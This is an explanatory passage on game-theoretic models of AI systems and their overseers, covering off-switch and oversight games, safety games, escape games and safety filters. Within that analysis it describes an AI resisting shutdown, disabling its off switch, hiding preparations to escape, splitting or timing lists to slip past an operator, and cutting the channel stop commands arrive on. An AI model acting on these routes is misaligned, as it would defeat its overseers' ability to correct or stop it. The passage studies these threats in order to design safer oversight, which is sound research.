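# Modelling AI systems as goal-pursuing agents in formal two-player games

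## What a two-player game model of an AI and a human contains

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that affect one another. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, date its founding to 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Scholars have since applied it to markets, auctions, war and evolution. Researchers in AI safety use it to reason about an AI system and the people who run it. They model the AI as one player and the human as the other, give each a set of possible moves and a goal, and work out what each would do. This turns a vague worry, such as whether a capable system would let people switch it off, into a question with a provable answer. The proof covers only the model, so applying the answer to a real system requires a separate argument that the model resembles it.

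### The parts of a game

A formal game specifies the players, the moves open to them, the order of play, what each player knows when it moves, the outcomes that follow, and each player's goal.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to clear old files off a server every night. The agent first lists the files to delete. On average, three lists in four are harmless, and the rest contain a file that somebody still needs. The agent cannot tell which lists are harmless, but the human operator can. The agent moves first. It can delete the files at once, send the list to the operator and wait, or leave the files alone. If it sends the list, the operator either approves it or stops the job. The possible outcomes are a harmless clean-up, a lost file, or an untouched server.

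The agent plays under partial observability, meaning it sees only part of the game's state. In a game of perfect information, such as chess, each player knows every earlier move when its turn comes.

A modeller can specify a player's goal as a winning condition or as a payoff. A winning condition is a rule that sorts courses of play into wins and losses, such as "no needed file ever disappears". A payoff, which economists also call utility, is a number for how good an outcome is, so a modeller can compare outcomes and average over them. Suppose the company's payoff is 4 for a harmless clean-up, −8 for a lost file and 0 for an untouched server. If deleting at once is harmless with probability ¾ and loses a file with probability ¼, its average payoff is ¾ × 4 − ¼ × 8 = 1 per night. The choice between the two matters because an agent that loses one needed file in ten years has lost under the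 winning condition but done rather well under the payoffs.

A strategy is a complete rule for what a player does after anything it may have observed. The operator may see either kind of list and has two responses to each, so she has four strategies, including approving only the harmful lists. The agent observes nothing useful before it moves and has three strategies. A winning strategy wins whatever the other player does. If the agent wins when no needed file disappears, its only winning strategy is to leave the files alone. Sending the list could lose, because a tired operator might approve a bad one. A player's winning region is the set of positions from which it has a winning strategy. The agent's winning region includes the start of the night but not the moment after a harmful list has gone out.

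### Equilibrium, and how far interests conflict

When players have payoffs, the usual prediction is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash showed in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

If the agent has the same payoff as the company, the result is a common-payoff game, in which the players differ only in what they know and can do. If the operator approves harmless lists and stops harmful ones, sending the list is worth ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0 = 3, compared with 1 for deleting at once and 0 for doing nothing. Neither player can improve on that, so it is an equilibrium. In a second equilibrium, the operator's rule is to stop every list that reaches her, so the agent does better to delete at once. Since no list ever reaches her, she gains nothing by changing the rule. The players then earn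 1 instead of 3, even though their interests are identical. Reasoning backwards from the last move rules out this second equilibrium, because an operator who did receive a harmless list would do better to approve it.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so the agent would get the reverse of the company's payoffs: 8 for a lost file and −4 for a good clean-up. This agent leaves the server alone because it cannot tell which lists are harmful, and deletions help the company on average. An observer who saw only the untouched server could not tell whether the agent was hostile or overly cautious.

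Most situations lie between these extremes. Game theorists call them mixed-motive games, in which the players agree about some outcomes and clash over others. If the agent earns 1 for every completed clean-up and 0 otherwise, whatever was on the list, both sides want the harmless lists deleted but disagree about the rest. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. In Turocy and von Stengel's version, each of two prisoners gets 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both testify, while a prisoner who testifies alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each prisoner gets more by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and get 1. The definition of game theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) allows for outcomes like this that none of the players intended.

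### The model with one decision-maker

Much of AI research starts from a simpler model than a two-player game, the Markov decision process. In it, a single decision-maker moves between states and collects rewards, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward, usually uses this model, and researchers in the field call a strategy a policy.

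To write the clean-up job as a Markov decision process, the modeller removes the operator as a player and puts her habits into the table of probabilities. The agent's best action then depends on how the modeller describes those habits. If the table records that she approves the harmless lists and stops the others, sending the list is still worth 3 to an agent with the company's payoff. If it records only that she approves three lists in four, regardless of content, sending is worth ¾ × 1 = 0.75, and the agent should delete at once. She has no payoff of her own in either version, so the model cannot be used to predict how she would respond if the agent changed its behaviour.

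A Markov game extends a Markov decision process by adding the human as a second player. It keeps the states and transition probabilities, but both players choose actions and each has its own reward. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI agent and a human overseer this way. The AI chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the human chooses whether to oversee. The human takes control of the action only when the AI asks and the human oversees.

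### Three castings of the AI

The AI in such a game can be the side that must keep things safe, a helper that shares the human's payoff, or a rival with its own goal. The table shows all three roles in the clean-up job. The figures for the helper and the rival are calculated for an operator who judges lists correctly.

| The AI's part | What it is after | Leave the files | Send the list | Delete at once |
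|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper of safety | No needed file disappears, whatever anyone else does | Wins | Can lose | Can lose |
| Helper | The company's payoff | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 for each completed clean-up | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The moves, the order of play and the information are the same in every row, but the best move is different each time. The helper waits for the human's decision, which the literature calls deference, while the rival bypasses her. Two researchers may therefore disagree about whether game theory predicts deference or resistance without either making a mathematical error.

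The player whose goal is to keep the system safe comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) models an agent in an adversarial environment and applies methods of this kind to simulated cars that must not hit other road users. A strategy that is safe in the worst case is also safe in milder ones, so the adversarial assumption is useful even though pedestrians are not trying to cause collisions.

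*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the AI as a helper. The robot has the same payoff as the human but is unsure what that payoff is, and the paper derives from this a reason for the robot to keep its off switch working. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also defines the robot's payoff as the realisation of human preferences, although the robot's moves include blocking its own shutdown.

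The rival's best move depends on its alternatives. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the likelihood of aggression depends on how much the AI expects from cooperation compared with conflict, and that an AI with a poorer chance of success also has less reason to try. In the clean-up job, the rival deletes at once because deleting is worth 1 and sending the list is worth 0.75. If the operator caught and reversed one in three unannounced deletions, deleting would be worth about 0.67, and the same agent, with the same goal, would do better to send the list.

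### From Turing's switch to Omohundro's chess robot

Alan Turing (1951) made an early reference to the off switch in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for the BBC's Third Programme. He considered machines that might come to think more intelligently than people, and said that even if people could keep them subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species ought to feel greatly humbled. His subject was human pride, and he mentioned the switch only in passing, as a move to which the machine has no reply.

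In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) claimed that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, and would break into other machines to copy itself. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot that is off can't play chess, so even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, nearly any action that keeps it running serves its goal better than one that lets somebody stop it.

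Omohundro uses the expected utility theorem, a result from economics, to justify treating a machine as if it had a payoff. Under the theorem, an agent must choose as if it were maximising the average of some payoff, or else it can lose resources for nothing. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles for ever. Omohundro expects a system that can inspect and rewrite itself to repair such flaws, if the repair does not take too many resources. Much depends on that condition, and the theorem alone does not show that any particular system will come to choose as the theorem describes. By "drives" Omohundro means tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, a qualification his critics sometimes overlook.

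Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument to a conditional: if the goal is good chess, and being off means no chess, then the player should try to stay on. The modeller supplies both conditions. The helper in the clean-up job does not satisfy them, because stopping the job sometimes gives it the highest payoff it can get.

### Games for training models

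Much of the research now published as game-theoretic alignment has a different purpose. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on language models that concentrates on post-training, when developers adapt an already capable model to human preferences. In the basic game, both players are versions of a language model. Each answers the same prompt, and a score that stands in for human judgement is used to estimate which answer people would probably prefer. In the simplest form of this game, the equilibrium model wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model. Other games pit an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, against a defender that learns to withstand them.

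Equilibrium in this work is a target for engineers. A model that reaches it is hard to beat on a given measure of preference. Neither equilibrium nor a proof that training converges predicts what the finished model will do when an operator tries to stop it.

### What the predictions assume

Cano Córdoba warns that formal guarantees are only as reliable as the model they are based on. In games between a human and an AI, these guarantees depend mostly on three groups of assumptions.

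One assumption in all three models is that the AI has a fixed goal, specified before play begins. That is reasonable for a chess program whose builders wrote the goal in. A learned system's behaviour comes from training, and whether any single goal predicts it has to be measured. Omohundro claims that systems will preserve their goals, but he allows exceptions. He credits Shulman with the most interesting one, which is that an agent in a conflict may gain by giving itself a desire for retribution and letting its opponent see it, because the threat deters the opponent.

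Such a model also requires the modeller to know the information structure, meaning who observes what and who knows that they do. Game theorists often make the rules common knowledge, so that each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In the clean-up job, the helper sends its list because it knows that the operator can tell good lists from bad. If it mistook her for someone who approves at random, it would delete at once, even though its goal would still be the company's payoff. Small changes in memory can matter just as much. In one of Cano Córdoba's examples, an agent that sees the state of the game one step late has a winning strategy if it can remember its own last action, but not otherwise.

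The remaining assumption is that the list of moves and outcomes is complete. Turocy and von Stengel consider it a strength of game theory that the modeller has to list the players and their options. This is useful, but a real player may find a move that is not on the list. The clean-up agent, for example, might split one alarming list into ten that look routine, or send them all at four in the morning. *The Oversight Game* rules out any human override once the AI acts alone, to isolate the AI's reasons for asking, but an actual operator might shut the AI down anyway. Omohundro similarly argues in his talk that a capable system will treat a barrier as another problem to solve, and that if its designers make it averse to changing its own code, it may build another agent to do the computing instead.

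## Games in which one side must reach or avoid an outcome

The agent that clears files off a server loses as soon as a needed file disappears, and nothing it does afterwards can change that. A winning condition of this kind depends only on whether play ever enters a certain set of positions. *Games on Graphs*, a textbook by Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), describes such a game as two players moving a token around a graph. The points are positions and the arrows are moves. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses the next arrow whenever the token is there, and play may go on forever.

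In a reachability game, one player wins if the token ever enters a target set, and the other wins if it never does. For the second player, the same game is a safety game. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) calls the players REACH and SAFE. If the target is a set of failures, a winning strategy for SAFE gives the engineer a safe controller, and a winning strategy for REACH exposes a bug.

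The AI can play either side. In the clean-up job, it plays SAFE against everything else that might happen to the server. A researcher worried about an AI escaping human control would make the AI REACH and the human SAFE.

### Working backwards from the target

In a small escape game constructed here for illustration, the AI chooses at position a between complying, which leads to h1, and preparing to break away, which leads to h2. At h1 the human overseer either lets it continue, which returns the game to a, or switches it off. She has the same choice at h2, but letting it continue there leads to b, where the AI's next move completes the escape. The AI wins if it escapes, and the human wins if it never does, either because she switches it off or because it complies forever.

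The standard way to solve such a game starts from the end. LaBRI's *Games and controller synthesis* (2021), a set of exercises from a computer science laboratory in Bordeaux, gives the procedure in a few lines:

1. Put every target position into a set.
2. Add each position where the attacker moves and at least one move leads into the set.
3. Add each position where the defender moves and all moves lead into the set.
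4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to add.

After k repetitions, the set contains exactly the positions from which the attacker can force a win within k moves. If the graph is finite, there are eventually no more positions to add, and the final set is the attacker's winning region.

In the escape game, the set starts with only the win. Position b joins it because the AI moves there and can go directly to the win. At h2 the human has one move into the set and one that stays outside it, so h2 is not added. From a, the AI can move only to h1 or h2, neither of which is in the set, so the computation stops. The AI's winning region therefore contains only b and the win. The human wins from every other position by switching the AI off at h2, and any move works for her at h1.

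Every position outside the final set belongs to the defender's winning region. If it is the defender's turn there, at least one move stays outside the set, because otherwise step 3 would have added the position. If it is the attacker's turn, no move leads into the set, because otherwise step 2 would have added the position. A defender who always picks a move that stays outside therefore never loses, and needs to know only where the token is now. The computation is also fast. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) bounds the running time for these sets, usually called attractors, by a multiple of the number of arrows in the graph.

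Removing a single arrow can reverse the result. Suppose the AI's preparations include disabling the off switch, so that at h2 the human can only let it continue. Then h2 joins the set, followed by position a, and the AI wins from the start. The human could still switch it off at h1, but the AI can avoid going there.

When positions include real-valued quantities such as water levels, the graph is infinite and the computation may never finish. No algorithm can decide every such game, even if one player never has a choice to make. Chatterjee and colleagues instead search for a certificate that REACH wins. The certificate assigns a number to each state. From any state whose number is zero or more, the number must fall by at least 1 per move, without going below zero, until play reaches the target. At least one of REACH's available moves must meet this condition, and all of SAFE's must. They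 tried the method on a game in which a stepmother pours one litre of water per turn into five buckets in a circle, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. The stepmother wins if a bucket overflows. Mathematicians already knew that she can force this if each bucket holds less than two litres, but earlier programs had found her strategy only for particular capacities. The new program found it for every capacity below two litres. Engineers who design controllers for cars and aircraft also use safety games over continuous quantities, with their own methods for solving them.

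### Why one side must have a winning strategy

Martin (2020), in *Determinacy of Infinitely Long Games*, calls a game determined if one of the players has a winning strategy. The backward computation proves that every reachability game on a finite graph is determined, because it places each position in one player's winning region. Ernst Zermelo studied the question of determinacy for chess in 1913. Any game of perfect information without draws or chance is determined if it must end after finitely many moves. Chess allows draws, so either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

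David Gale and F. M. Stewart extended the result in 1953 to endless games in which any win for one particular player is settled after finitely many moves. Reachability games qualify, because a token that reaches the target does so after finitely many moves. Their argument also works on infinite graphs. Suppose REACH has no winning strategy from the current position. If it is REACH's turn, no move leads to a position from which it has one, and if it is SAFE's turn, at least one move leads to a position from which REACH still has none. If SAFE always chooses such a move, the token never reaches the target, because REACH would already have won there.

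Other conditions cannot be decided at any finite point in the game. One example is the requirement that an AI eventually respond to every stop request. However long the game has lasted, a pending request may still get its response, and a new request may still arrive. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that games with such conditions are also determined, as long as the condition is a Borel set, meaning one that can be built from conditions of Gale and Stewart's kind by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Mathematicians can use the axiom of choice to construct games that are not determined, but the theorem covers any condition an engineer is likely to write down.

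For a fully observed AI system, determinacy means that either the overseer has a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever it does, or the system has a strategy that defeats her whatever she does.

All these theorems assume perfect information. Each player sees the opponent's move before answering it, and a complete set of good answers is a winning strategy. If the players cannot see each other's moves, there may be no winning strategy for either of them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every throw has a reply that beats it, but neither player can use that reply because they throw at the same time.

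### An overseer who cannot see preparations

Now suppose that the human in the escape game cannot tell h1 from h2. She could still win by switching the AI off at the first opportunity, so suppose also that she loses if she switches off a complying AI, as a company might if it depended on the AI's work. Her loss counts as a win for the AI, which keeps the game zero-sum.

Neither side now has a winning strategy. The human's plan to switch the AI off in the fifth round fails if the AI is still complying then, and a plan never to switch it off fails if the AI prepares at once. Whichever round the AI chooses to prepare in, the human may switch it off in that round, and if it always complies, it loses to a human who never switches it off.

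Both sides can still randomise. Let the job last T rounds, with a win for the human if she reaches the end without an escape or a mistaken switch-off. Until play is decided, neither side learns anything useful along the way. The human knows only that the AI is still running, and the AI knows only that she has not switched it off. Each side's plan therefore comes down to picking a round in advance, or picking "never". With two rounds the possible results for the human are these:

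| The AI prepares in | She switches off in round 1 | She switches off in round 2 | She never switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Wins | Loses: escape | Loses: escape |
| Round 2 | Loses: AI was complying | Wins | Loses: escape |
| Never | Loses: AI was complying | Loses: AI was complying | Wins |

She wins only if the picks match. With T rounds there are T + 1 options, and if she picks among them with equal probability, she matches the AI's pick with probability 1/(T + 1), whatever the AI picks. If the AI also picks with equal probability, no plan gives her a better chance. The highest probability of winning she can guarantee is therefore 1/(T + 1), which is one half for a single round, one in eleven for ten rounds, and less than 1% for a hundred.

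*Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) analyses a well-known game with the same structure and no last round. A runner hiding behind a bush wants to get home, and an opponent has one snowball. If the opponent throws while the runner is hiding, the snowball is wasted and the runner gets home safely, just as the overseer loses by switching off too early. A runner who dashes with probability ε in each round gets home with probability at least 1 − ε. No strategy is best, because a runner who never dashes stays behind the bush for ever if the opponent never throws, and one who dashes with positive probability in some round risks being hit in that round. A patient enough AI in the runner's position could hold the human's chance of winning below any positive number, but never at exactly zero. At ε = 1%, it would wait a hundred rounds on average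 before dashing.

Computer scientists call this limit-sure winning. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) considers a team of attackers who cannot coordinate their random choices. It proves that deciding whether such a team can win limit-surely is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves this problem quickly in every case.

The figure of 1/(T + 1) applies to an overseer who has no evidence. If a monitor caught half of all preparations and never gave a false alarm, she could switch the AI off only when the monitor raised an alarm, and would win at least half the time however long the job lasted. Even without a monitor, the figure is only what she can guarantee against every possible AI, including one whose goal is to be switched off by mistake, and few real systems are likely to have that goal.

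### Building a machine that wins against anyone

Engineers also use these games to construct programs. In reactive synthesis, a problem the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957, an engineer writes a specification and an algorithm looks for a program that meets it whatever inputs arrive. The machine plays against its environment, which is everything it does not control, including its human users. A winning strategy for the machine is a program that is correct by construction, and if there is no winning strategy, no program can meet the specification.

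Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards Neural-Guided Program Synthesis for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, write specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One of their examples requires the machine to produce an output at the next step exactly when it receives a signal now, which a program can easily do. No program could meet a specification that required the output to predict the next signal, because the environment could always do the opposite of what the machine predicted.

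To solve the general problem, Camacho and McIlraith turn it into a series of safety games. An algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton, which follows the play and enters marked states when it detects a possible violation. The play meets the specification if every run of the automaton enters marked states only finitely many times. The engineer then picks a limit k and counts the game as lost once any run has entered them k times. This makes it a safety game that the backward computation can solve. If the system cannot win, the engineer raises k and tries again, up to a known maximum.

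In the worst case, the computation required grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, roughly as 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds four billion at n = 5. Camacho and McIlraith therefore trained a neural network to guide the search and verified the resulting programs afterwards, so a bad guess by the network could slow the search but not compromise correctness. The guidance worked for relatively small specifications, which might be enough for a circuit or a lift. It is far from enough for a language-model agent, whose inputs include anything a person can type and whose users could not express what they want from it as a formula.

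### A fully hostile environment is a "bold abstraction"

*Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) calls the fully antagonistic environment a "bold abstraction", since a real environment, such as a program's users, has its own goals, which are rarely the exact opposite of the machine's. Engineers keep using the abstraction because it is simple and, as with the simulated cars, errs on the side of safety. But it can rule out every program even when a good one exists for the machine's actual users, or produce a program too cautious to be of much use.

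Brenguier and colleagues show a flaw in the obvious repair, which is to require the machine to succeed only when the environment achieves its own goal. The machine can satisfy this weaker condition by making the environment fail, so a clause meant to describe a cooperative human gives the machine a reason to interfere with her. For example, an agent that must obey any stop commands that arrive can meet its specification by cutting the channel they arrive on.

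Brenguier and colleagues prefer to assume that the environment plays sensibly for its own goal. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opposing strategy and better against at least one. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it, and a rational player has no reason to use a strategy that isn't admissible. The machine needs an admissible strategy that wins against every admissible strategy of the environment.

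This assumption changes the result of the T-round escape game. Suppose the AI wants only to escape and gains nothing from a mistaken switch-off. Preparing in round 1 then dominates every other plan, because it fails only if the human switches the AI off in round 1, in which case every other plan fails too. Knowing this, she switches it off in round 1 and is certain to win, whereas without the assumption about the AI's goal she could guarantee only a 1/(T + 1) chance of winning. If the assumption is wrong and the AI is compliant, the same strategy makes her shut down a harmless system every time.

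Other researchers avoid assumptions about the opponent's goal. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that must grasp a bin that a nearby human can always move away. The robot has no winning strategy, but it still has reason to try. Muvvala and colleagues divide positions into a winning region, a losing region from which the robot cannot succeed even with help, and a pending region from which it can succeed if the human cooperates. They prove that the robot always has an admissible strategy, which amounts to doing its best. Once they account for the robot's energy use, though, an admissible strategy can rely too much on the human's help. The robot may pass up a guaranteed success for one that uses less energy but depends on the human. They therefore look for admissible strategies that also take a guaranteed success wherever one is available,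 and prove that these always exist too.

*Playing Against Opponents With Limited Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2020) models a robot that shares a workspace with a human who could block its path forever. The human may have any goal, but she cannot see the robot's internal state and has limited memory, so she cannot tailor her behaviour to defeat it. The robot can watch how she reacts and work around her habits, as long as it avoids getting trapped while it learns. People probably behave more like this than like a perfectly hostile opponent. Hidden information again causes difficulty, because these games are not determined. Deciding whether the robot can win is PSPACE-complete even when the human has no memory, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP.

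A more direct approach is to find out what people do. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) started from a computer simulation of a driver's perception and decisions. They used a learning algorithm to query the simulation and build a small automaton from its responses. They then made this automaton the human player in a safety game and computed a strategy for the car's automation.

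The resulting guarantee holds only if the driver behaves as the automaton does. This is a real limitation because a finite automaton can only approximate the simulation, which is itself a theory of how people drive. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose testing each strategy against the full simulation and refining the automaton where it fails, but they had not yet done this in their case study. Treating the environment as hostile is a bold assumption, but it does not need revising when drivers change their habits.

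### Degrees of harm, and rewards for a learning system

Under a winning condition, all losses count as equally bad, even when some would clearly be worse in practice. In the one-round version of the escape game, a mistaken switch-off is as bad as an escape, so the human's best strategy is to toss a coin. If an escape instead carried a penalty of 1,000 and a mistaken switch-off a penalty of 1, she should switch off with probability 1,000/1,001, which keeps her expected penalty just under 1 whatever the AI does.

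The analysis also ignores probability. If a car's brakes fail once in a billion journeys, the car has no winning strategy for avoiding collisions, and the analysis ranks it no higher than a car whose brakes fail every week. Nor does the analysis distinguish between two winning programs, even if one uses far more fuel or human attention than the other.

Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards, so a designer who wants a system to learn a winning condition has to translate it into rewards. For reachability, Kiefer and colleagues give a reward of 1 to every play that reaches the target and 0 to every other play, so the average reward equals the probability of success. For safety, the designer can give a reward of −1 when play first enters a forbidden position. Both translations are exact for a learner that maximises its average total reward and receives no other rewards.

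Many learners discount future rewards, however, and that can change which strategy is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward n steps away is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ. A route that is certain to reach the target in ten steps is then worth about 0.35, while a route that gets there in one step half the time is worth 0.45, so the learner prefers the riskier route. Raising the factor to 0.99 fixes this case but fails if the safe route takes a hundred steps. In any known finite Markov decision process, some factor close enough to 1 gives the right strategy, but a learner that does not yet know its environment cannot tell how close the factor must be.

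Conditions that depend on history need extra memory. An agent that must stop after the second warning cannot learn this from rewards attached to its present state unless the state records how many warnings it has had. The automata used in reactive synthesis can keep this record. However, an average reward cannot express the requirement that a strategy win in every possible course of play. Tossing a coin until it lands heads succeeds with probability 1, so it has the same average reward as a strategy that cannot fail, even though an endless run of tails remains possible.

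Camacho and McIlraith therefore changed what the learner optimises. In their version, the value of a position is the largest number of complaints the environment can force from there, and the machine chooses the action with the lowest value. They show that repeatedly updating these values converges to a solution of the safety game.

Most systems also have a task, and the reward for completing it can outweigh the expected penalty for risking a forbidden outcome. With a reward of 1 for a finished clean-up and a penalty of 100 for a lost file, the clean-up agent gains on average from any deletion with less than about a 1% chance of losing one. Cano Córdoba keeps the safety condition out of the reward and enforces it with a shield, a separate component that engineers derive from the safety game. The shield blocks any action that would take the system out of its winning region, and the learner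 earns its rewards with the remaining actions.

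## Safety guarantees against the worst human action

Deriving a shield from a finite safety game requires listing every position and move in advance. Engineers who design automatic control systems for aircraft and cars have a similar safeguard for continuous quantities such as distance and speed. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose extending it to any AI that interacts with people, including chatbots. They define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times. The AI must never violate these needs, and its objective is to pursue the person's values within that constraint.

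In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help making food. Telling the child to put a bowl in the microwave is harmless in itself, but the child may then pick a metal one, so a safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl. The model needs a second player because the safety of an answer depends on what the child might do next.

### A game against an imagined adversary

The second player is a virtual adversary that picks the worst action the AI considers possible for the human. It does not represent the child's goals, since the child does not want to start a fire. In *Differential Game Logic*, Platzer (2014) calls this analytic competition because the engineer assumes an opponent only to find the worst case.

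The state of the game is the AI's internal state, z, which contains everything the AI represents about the world, the user and their conversation. For each internal state, the designer specifies a set of allowable human actions that the adversary can choose from. The adversary can also choose any state of the user's mind consistent with what the AI knows. The model thus handles partial observability by requiring the AI to assume the worst about whatever it cannot see.

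A safety margin function, ℓ(z), measures how far the AI is from failure and is negative inside the set of failures. For a car, it might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The AI tries to make the smallest margin that ever occurs as large as possible, and the adversary tries to make it as small as possible, so the game is zero-sum. The value function V(z) is the result when both play their best from z onwards:

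V(z) = max over AI strategies, min over allowable human strategies, of the smallest ℓ from z onwards

If V(z) is zero or more, the AI can avoid failure from state z whatever allowable actions the human takes. The set of such states is the maximal safe set, the counterpart of a winning region on a finite graph. If V(z) is negative, the worst allowable human behaviour leads to failure whatever the AI does. Because V(z) is based on the smallest margin rather than a sum of rewards, later good moments cannot make up for a bad one.

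The value function also satisfies a recursion:

V(z) = maxₐ minₕ min{ℓ(z), V(z′)}

Here a is the AI's action, h is an allowable human action and z′ is the state that follows. The value is the smaller of the current safety margin and the next state's value, assuming the AI chooses its best action and the human responds with the worst allowable one. Bajcsy and Fisac average V(z′) over what the AI may observe next, which weakens the guarantee if observations are random. Suppose an action leads to a value of 2 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise. The average is 1.7, so the action looks safe, but one time in ten it leads to a state where the AI can no longer guarantee safety.

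Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the branch of control theory that computes such values for continuous systems. Platzer proves that games mixing continuous motion with discrete decisions are determined if both players have perfect information, but computing their winning regions may take infinitely many steps. Engineers therefore usually approximate the values on a grid of states. With a hundred grid points per variable, a car described by two coordinates and a heading needs a million points, and each additional variable multiplies that number by a hundred.

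### A vehicle approaching a pedestrian

In an example invented for illustration, a vehicle travelling at speed 3 brakes for a pedestrian ahead. It cuts its speed by 1 before each move, so it travels 2 units, then 1 unit, and then stands still. The pedestrian may walk up to 1 unit closer during each move. Contact counts as a failure only while the vehicle is moving. The margin is the gap between them, and a margin of exactly zero counts as a narrow escape.

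The recursion starts from the end. At speed 1 the vehicle is about to stop, so the value is the current gap. At speed 2 the vehicle travels 1 more unit while the pedestrian takes one step, so the value is the gap minus 2. At speed 3 the next move closes the gap by up to 3 more, 2 from the vehicle and 1 from the pedestrian, so the value is the gap minus 5. At speed 3 the vehicle therefore needs a gap of at least 5 to guarantee safety.

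If the pedestrian stands still, a gap of 3 is enough. If she may move 2 units at a time, the vehicle needs a gap of 7. The vehicle, its brakes and the definition of failure are the same in all three cases, so the guarantee depends on which actions the designer allows her. If the designer allows one unit and she runs two, a vehicle that began braking at a gap of 5 hits her on its second move. If the designer places no limit on her step, no gap is large enough for a vehicle at speed 2 or 3. The vehicle is then safe only if it has already stopped, or if it is at speed 1 and stops before she steps.

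Control engineers call such a set of assumptions the operational design domain. In aircraft collision avoidance, it limits each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. People who talk to chatbots have no comparable physical limits. If the child may do anything, no advice about the microwave is safe, because the child could ignore it and use a metal bowl. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could rule out reckless behaviour, such as a harmful act by someone who knows the consequences. They also suggest sampling possible human replies from a language model, though a sample may miss a rare reply that leads to harm.

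Designers can also change what the machine can do. Hajnorouzi and colleagues recommend either this or a more detailed human model when no safe strategy exists. If the vehicle could cut its speed by 2 before each move, it would travel only 1 unit before stopping and would need a gap of 2 instead of 5.

### Overriding actions that would leave the safe set

An AI that maximized only its safety margin would be of little use. A vehicle, for example, would stay parked. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore let the AI pursue its task and add a safety filter. The filter has a fallback strategy, which aims only to avoid failure, and a monitor, which predicts whether the fallback would still work after the AI's proposed action. If it would, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes another action, such as the one given by the fallback strategy.

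Suppose the vehicle's task strategy is to hold speed 3 for as long as possible. Holding it for one more move closes the gap by up to 4 units, and the vehicle then needs 5 units to stop. The filter lets it continue at a gap of 9 but brakes at 8. The other assumptions about the pedestrian give different thresholds:

| Largest step she may take | Gap needed to brake safely from speed 3 | Smallest gap at which the filter lets the vehicle hold speed 3 |
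|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 12 |

The more cautious the designer's assumption, the earlier the vehicle brakes, even for pedestrians who never move.

Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem that, with a filter of this kind, the AI's internal state never enters the failure set if the monitor rates the starting state as safe under the fallback and the human takes only allowable actions. This holds for any fallback whose success the monitor predicts accurately, but the filter must intervene more often when the fallback is poor. For example, a vehicle whose fallback waited one move before braking would need a gap of 9 to be safe at speed 3.

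The theorem also places no condition on the AI's task strategy, so in principle it covers a misaligned AI as well as a helpful one. That requires a filter the AI cannot disable or mislead, and Bajcsy and Fisac require that no unauthorised party can remove or alter the mechanism.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns failures as the AI represents them. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the true failure set, which includes states of the world and of the person's mind, from the set of internal states in which the AI judges that it may have failed. In their example, a chatbot makes a subtly racist remark and cannot detect its effect on the user. The theorem's conclusion could therefore hold for a conversation that harmed someone.

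### Filters that run on a learned model

The theorem takes the AI's model of the world as given, but in most modern systems developers have to train that model from data. A world model is a learned system that compresses observations, such as camera images, into an internal state and predicts how each action will change it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built safety filters that work entirely within such a model. They trained a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe to supply the margin. One of their internal states had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so they used reinforcement learning to approximate the value function.

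In their recursion, the robot picks the action with the best predicted value, and no second player picks the worst reply. *When World Models Lie* (2026) defines the value function in the same way. Experiments with these filters therefore test whether the method works with a learned world model, but they don't test it against the worst human action.

Learning also changes the recursion. To make repeated updates converge, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version:

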